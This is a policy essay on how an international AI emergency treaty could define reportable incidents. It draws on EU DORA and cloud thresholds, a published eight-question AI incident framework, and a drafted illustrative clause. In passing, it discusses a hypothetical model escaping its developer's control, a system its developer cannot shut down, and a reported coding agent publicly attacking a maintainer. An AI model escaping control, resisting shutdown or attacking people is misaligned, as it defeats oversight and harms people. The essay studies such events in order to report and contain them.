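The percentage lowers the threshold for small companies, for which the fixed amount would be too high. It applies to companies with a turnover below €10 million, so one with a turnover of €2 million has to report a loss above €100,000. A company with a turnover of €10 billion has to report a loss above €500,000, which is only 0.005% of its turnover.

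Some thresholds depend on how many users an incident affects. A cloud company has to report an incident that limits its service for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is smaller. If it can't count the users, it should use its estimate of the possible maximum. This is a good rule for an emergency because a company that is unsure how many users are affected has to lean towards reporting. If an incident compromises data, the user threshold applies only to accidents, so a company that suspects malice has to report however few users are affected.

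The European Commission's regulation also deals with one kind of splitting by treating several smaller incidents as one if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together exceed the limit for financial loss. Three outages that cost a large company €200,000 each would therefore count as one incident costing €600,000. But companies add up only losses, not durations, so three 25-minute outages do not become a reportable 75-minute outage.

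Under the entry on trade secrets, a developer that also sells cloud services might have to report the theft of its model's weights before anyone was hurt, whereas California's statute requires a report of such a theft only after an injury or death. The regulation doesn't mention model weights, so this reading is an inference and a court might disagree.

### Two thresholds out of six

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report "major" computer incidents. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves malicious, unauthorized access that could lead to data losses or meets at least two of six thresholds.

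| Threshold | Main ways to meet it |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that matters to the business |
| Time | The incident lasts over 24 hours, or a critical service is down for over 2 hours |
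| Geography | An impact in two or more EU countries |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | Actual or likely costs above €100,000 |

Suppose a bank's payment app fails for three hours. The failure affects 40,000 of the app's 500,000 users, all in one country, and costs the bank €60,000. It meets only the threshold for time, so the bank doesn't have to report it. If a newspaper then covers the failure, it also meets the threshold for reputation and becomes reportable. The bank has some control over its cost estimate but much less over the newspaper. An AI treaty could use outside evidence similarly, though press coverage wouldn't help with an event that a government had kept secret.

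Requiring two thresholds reduces false alarms, but it can miss an event that is very bad in only one respect. DORA avoids the most obvious gap by requiring no second threshold when there is malicious access. An AI clause that required two kinds of harm would need a similar exception for an escaped model, which might not have caused any harm yet.

DORA's rule on repeated incidents is broader than the one for cloud companies. All but the smallest firms must check every month whether incidents with the same root cause would together count as major under any of the thresholds, not just the one for cost.

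### DORA's first year

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) from the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs). Most incidents qualified as major because of how long they lasted or how many clients, counterparties or transactions they affected. About 16% met the threshold for reputation.

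Almost 60% of the incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none. This could mean that the thresholds are too low. The ESAs suggest that firms detected the incidents early and contained them. Some of the firms may also have been small. If a firm has 2,000 clients, an incident that affects 201 of them meets the first threshold. The published totals don't show which explanation matters most.

Firms also applied the thresholds differently, even though many are numerical. One firm interpreted them in its own way for so long that it inflated its sector's total. Some firms entered dates where the form asked how much money they had recovered. More than three-quarters of the incidents came from banking and payments, where similar reporting duties had existed since 2018. The ESAs give this as one possible reason for the high share, along with shared computer systems and heavy use by consumers.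 An AI treaty should probably expect uneven reporting in its first few years, even if it is well worded.

Under DORA, a firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours and a final report within another month. The 24-hour limit makes it harder to delay a notice by putting off the classification. NIS2 is weaker on this point because its deadlines start only when the company has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has happened.

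Firms were less reliable about submitting final reports. By 5 February 2026, about 15% of the major incidents notified in 2025 still had no final report, and the ESAs left them out of the analysis. Some of these reports may not have been late, because an updated intermediate report restarts the one-month period. For an emergency treaty, a prompt first notice would matter much more than a complete final report.

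A single failure can also produce many reports, because each affected firm files its own. An outage of the euro area's main payment system in February and a blackout in Spain and Portugal in April both caused visible peaks in reports. If a widely used AI model failed in 100 countries, a treaty secretariat could receive 100 notices of one event, so each notice should identify the model involved.

DORA's first year is decent evidence that thousands of organizations can use a hybrid trigger. It doesn't show how many incidents they failed to report, or whether a simpler trigger would have worked better. Unlike governments, financial firms also need their supervisors' permission to do business, which gives them a reason to report.

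### Eight questions for an AI incident

Gomez and colleagues designed the most detailed hybrid known for international AI incidents. Officials work through eight questions in order and reach one of three outcomes: escalate (the incident needs international coordination), alert (other countries need information or help), or discard.

| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Discard if it didn't; keep the case open if the evidence is weak |
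| 2 | Do existing laws exclude the system, for example because it is military? | Discard if they do |
| 3 | Has one of three especially dangerous events happened? | Escalate immediately |
| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Assess their combined harm |
| 5 | Has any recognized kind of harm reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")? | Escalate |
| 6 | Has the incident harmed people in two countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate if harm in two countries is confirmed, if containment requires action abroad, or if the spreading harm is irreversible; otherwise alert |
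| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate |
| 8 | Was this a near miss that could have reached level 4, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? | Alert if both are true; otherwise discard |

Each of the three events in step 3 triggers notification automatically. The first is that a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is that someone has stolen the weights of a model that would significantly increase the risk of misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained. The third is that the developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down an AI system. The escaped model would probably meet the third condition within hours. Chatham House supports a similar idea, in which governments agree on "red lines" before a crisis and crossing one activates a protocol such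 as threat reporting.

Step 4 is linking incidents, which Gomez and colleagues call clustering. Incidents count together if they happen within about 30 days and share a technical cause, such as the same model. The period is 60 days if they share a similar use or group of users, and 90 days if different models show the same behavior. The hospital injuries from the faulty update would therefore count as one incident with 60 casualties if investigators traced them to the same update within the month.

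Gomez and colleagues chose these questions from 27 candidates. They rejected one about whether somebody had acted on purpose, because officials can rarely tell at the start. DORA and NIS2 do consider malice, which is probably easier to recognize in a computer break-in than in a model's behavior.

The design is unclear about severe accidents that stay within one country. In the flow chart, a level 4 harm is enough to trigger escalation, but a summary by Gomez and colleagues also requires the incident to spread across borders. If officials gave a level 4 rating to the ferry accident that injured 60 people in its home harbor, their state would have to escalate it under the flow chart but not under the summary. The summary's version seems better for a duty to warn other states.

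### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the framework by applying its questions to ten reported incidents. They then changed some of the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-backed hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage; sexualized deepfakes made with Grok, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak; psychological harm among chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; a related effort to plant disinformation in the data that AI models learn from |
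| Alert (2) | An exposed database with about 1.5 million access tokens from a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets; a school shooting in Canada by a user whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged but allegedly not reported to the authorities |

The questions worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a clear role, such as the espionage, and less well for harm that builds up from many small cases. The deepfakes and the psychological harm both reached only level 3 in several categories, and the severity scale has no way to combine categories. Gomez and colleagues attribute the escalation of these two cases to severity in one place and to cross-border spread in another. The second explanation fits the scores better.

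A 90-day limit for clustering incidents would also have expired before investigators linked the Russian campaigns to each other, which they did months or years after the campaigns happened. The framework groups incidents by a shared model, behavior or use, so it has no category for incidents that share only an attacker.

From this work, Gomez and colleagues identified four weaknesses in current AI laws:

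- **Waiting for harm.** The laws mostly require confirmed harm before a developer has to report.
- **Judging incidents one at a time.** California's figures refer to "a single incident", and the EU AI Act has no working method for adding up linked incidents.
- **Tests that nobody can apply quickly.** Before a duty officer can identify a breach of fundamental rights, somebody has to list the relevant obligations and decide what a breach would look like in a company's data.
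- **Treating continuing harm as an event.** Laws built around separate events don't fit psychological harm among chatbot users.

When a test is hard to apply, Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable stand-ins for it before an incident. For continuing harm, Gomez and colleagues borrow from how banks monitor fraud. Companies would agree on what to measure, measure it continuously, and report unusual changes. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users had mental health risk factors. If a regulator set a limit of 0.1% (an invented figure), that rate would not require a notice, but a jump to 0.12% would. The limit is a rule, but choosing it requires a judgment about how much harm is tolerable.

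The test is useful for finding faults but is much weaker evidence that the framework works. Gomez and colleagues tested their own design on ten cases they chose to cover particular risks, and they acknowledge that others might answer the questions differently. The three discarded cases also provide little evidence about false alarms. In one, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The second was military, and in the third AI was not a cause. None of the ten was an ordinary, minor AI failure, so the test can't show whether the later questions would filter out the hundreds of these that officials might see in a year.

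### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines an automatic list, a presumption, a catch-all and a review date. It is an illustration, and no treaty or published proposal contains it.

> **1. Listed events.** A state shall notify the secretariat within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that:
> (a) an AI model has copied itself outside its developer's control;
> (b) somebody has stolen the weights of a frontier model that is not publicly available; or
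> (c) an AI system has given somebody expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
>
> **2. Presumption.** A state shall notify the secretariat within 24 hours of learning that an AI event has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, counting all harm from the same fault within six months, in any country. It may then withdraw the notice by showing that the event poses no risk to other states.
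>
> **3. Other events.** A state shall notify the secretariat within 72 hours of learning of any other AI event that may cause serious harm in another state, including a near miss that reveals such a danger. A state may not rely on paragraph 1 or 2 as a reason for not notifying.
>
> **4. Review.** A technical panel shall review the list in paragraph 1 every year and the number of people in paragraph 2 every five years. Its changes take effect after 90 days unless a third of the states object.

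The list needs to be reviewed more often than the number because new kinds of AI event may appear every year. Under paragraph 4, the panel's changes go through if governments do nothing.

In the escaped model example, officials are about 80% sure that the model has escaped six hours after it copies itself. That gives them reasonable grounds, so paragraph 1 applies and the state has another 24 hours to notify. The state doesn't have to predict how much harm the model will do.

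A faulty update to hospital software might injure 16 patients in each of three countries. The total is 48, so the presumption doesn't apply, and each government may know only about its own 16 patients. But if hospitals abroad still use the software, paragraph 3 requires a notice because the fault may seriously harm patients there. If only one country uses the software, no notice is necessary. Paragraph 3 leads to the right answer in both cases if officials apply it honestly.

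In one hypothetical case, thousands of AI purchasing agents built by different companies start copying each other's orders for a sedative that surgeons rely on. Within two days, wholesalers in a dozen countries have run out. Only paragraph 3 covers this event, because no model has escaped, nobody has stolen anything, and no patient has died yet. Some officials might call it an ordinary shortage, but a dozen governments can see it, and only one of them has to be willing to alert the rest.

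A catch-all clause therefore works best for events that several countries can see. An escape or a theft may be visible to only one government, so drafters have more reason to put them on the automatic list. Listing them stops a government from arguing that they weren't serious enough to require notification, though it doesn't make them easier for outsiders to detect.

Under the presumption, the state has to give notice of the ferry accident because it caused 60 serious injuries, but the state can withdraw the notice once it shows that the steering error threatens nobody abroad. If foreign ferries use the same steering software, the notice stands.

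### Whether a hybrid has both faults

Critics could object that this clause combines the faults of rules and standards. Officials can still keep a casualty count at 48 or decide that an event doesn't amount to "serious harm" under the catch-all clause.

However, they now have to do both. As an invented example, suppose the list and the number together miss 40% of the events that states ought to notify, and that officials obey them whenever they apply. Suppose too that officials would stay silent about half of all serious events under an open standard alone. If they also stay silent about half of the events that the rules miss, the hybrid misses 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, compared with 40% for the rules alone and 50% for the standard alone.

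This is probably too optimistic, because a government that has worked to keep the count at 48 will also read the catch-all clause narrowly. At worst, officials would never use paragraph 3 and the hybrid would miss 40%, the same as the rules alone.

A hybrid can still do worse than a standard alone. Officials may assume that the drafters would have listed any event they wanted to hear about. Suppose this raises the rate of silence under the catch-all clause from 50% to 80%. The hybrid then misses 32% of serious events, which is still an improvement. But if the list and the number missed 70% of serious events, the hybrid would miss 56%, and the standard alone would have been slightly better. The last sentence of paragraph 3 is meant to reduce this risk, and published examples of unlisted events would also help.

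The objection is more convincing about false alarms, because each test adds its own. If the rules wrongly cover 2% of minor events and the catch-all clause covers 3% of the rest, a year with 980 minor events produces about 48 needless notices, while the rules alone would produce about 20. This is a good reason to make notices easy for states to withdraw. Three tests are also harder to learn than one, and DORA's first year suggests that some notifiers will misapply them.

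### Which part should prevail

The numerical threshold in a hybrid trigger can conflict with the treaty's purpose. It can require a notice that the purpose doesn't, as after the ferry accident, or fail to require one that the purpose does, as with the 48 patients.

An emergency treaty should require a notice whenever either the rule or the standard calls for one. The standard can then add to a state's duties, but it can excuse the state only after other governments have received the warning. Likewise, published guidance could give examples that confirm an event is notifiable, but it shouldn't narrow the text. The Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act would narrow the Act's text for fundamental rights.

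The drawback is that a government below the numerical threshold can no longer be sure that it need not notify. A government with 48 casualties still has to consider paragraph 3, so the trigger loses some of the certainty that makes rules attractive.

The European Commission made the opposite choice for cloud companies by describing its criteria as exhaustive, so an incident that meets none of them isn't significant, even if it might otherwise fit the directive's broader wording. An exhaustive list is reasonable for companies, which might otherwise report almost everything for fear of a fine, but a government reluctant to report an emergency would use it to justify not reporting.
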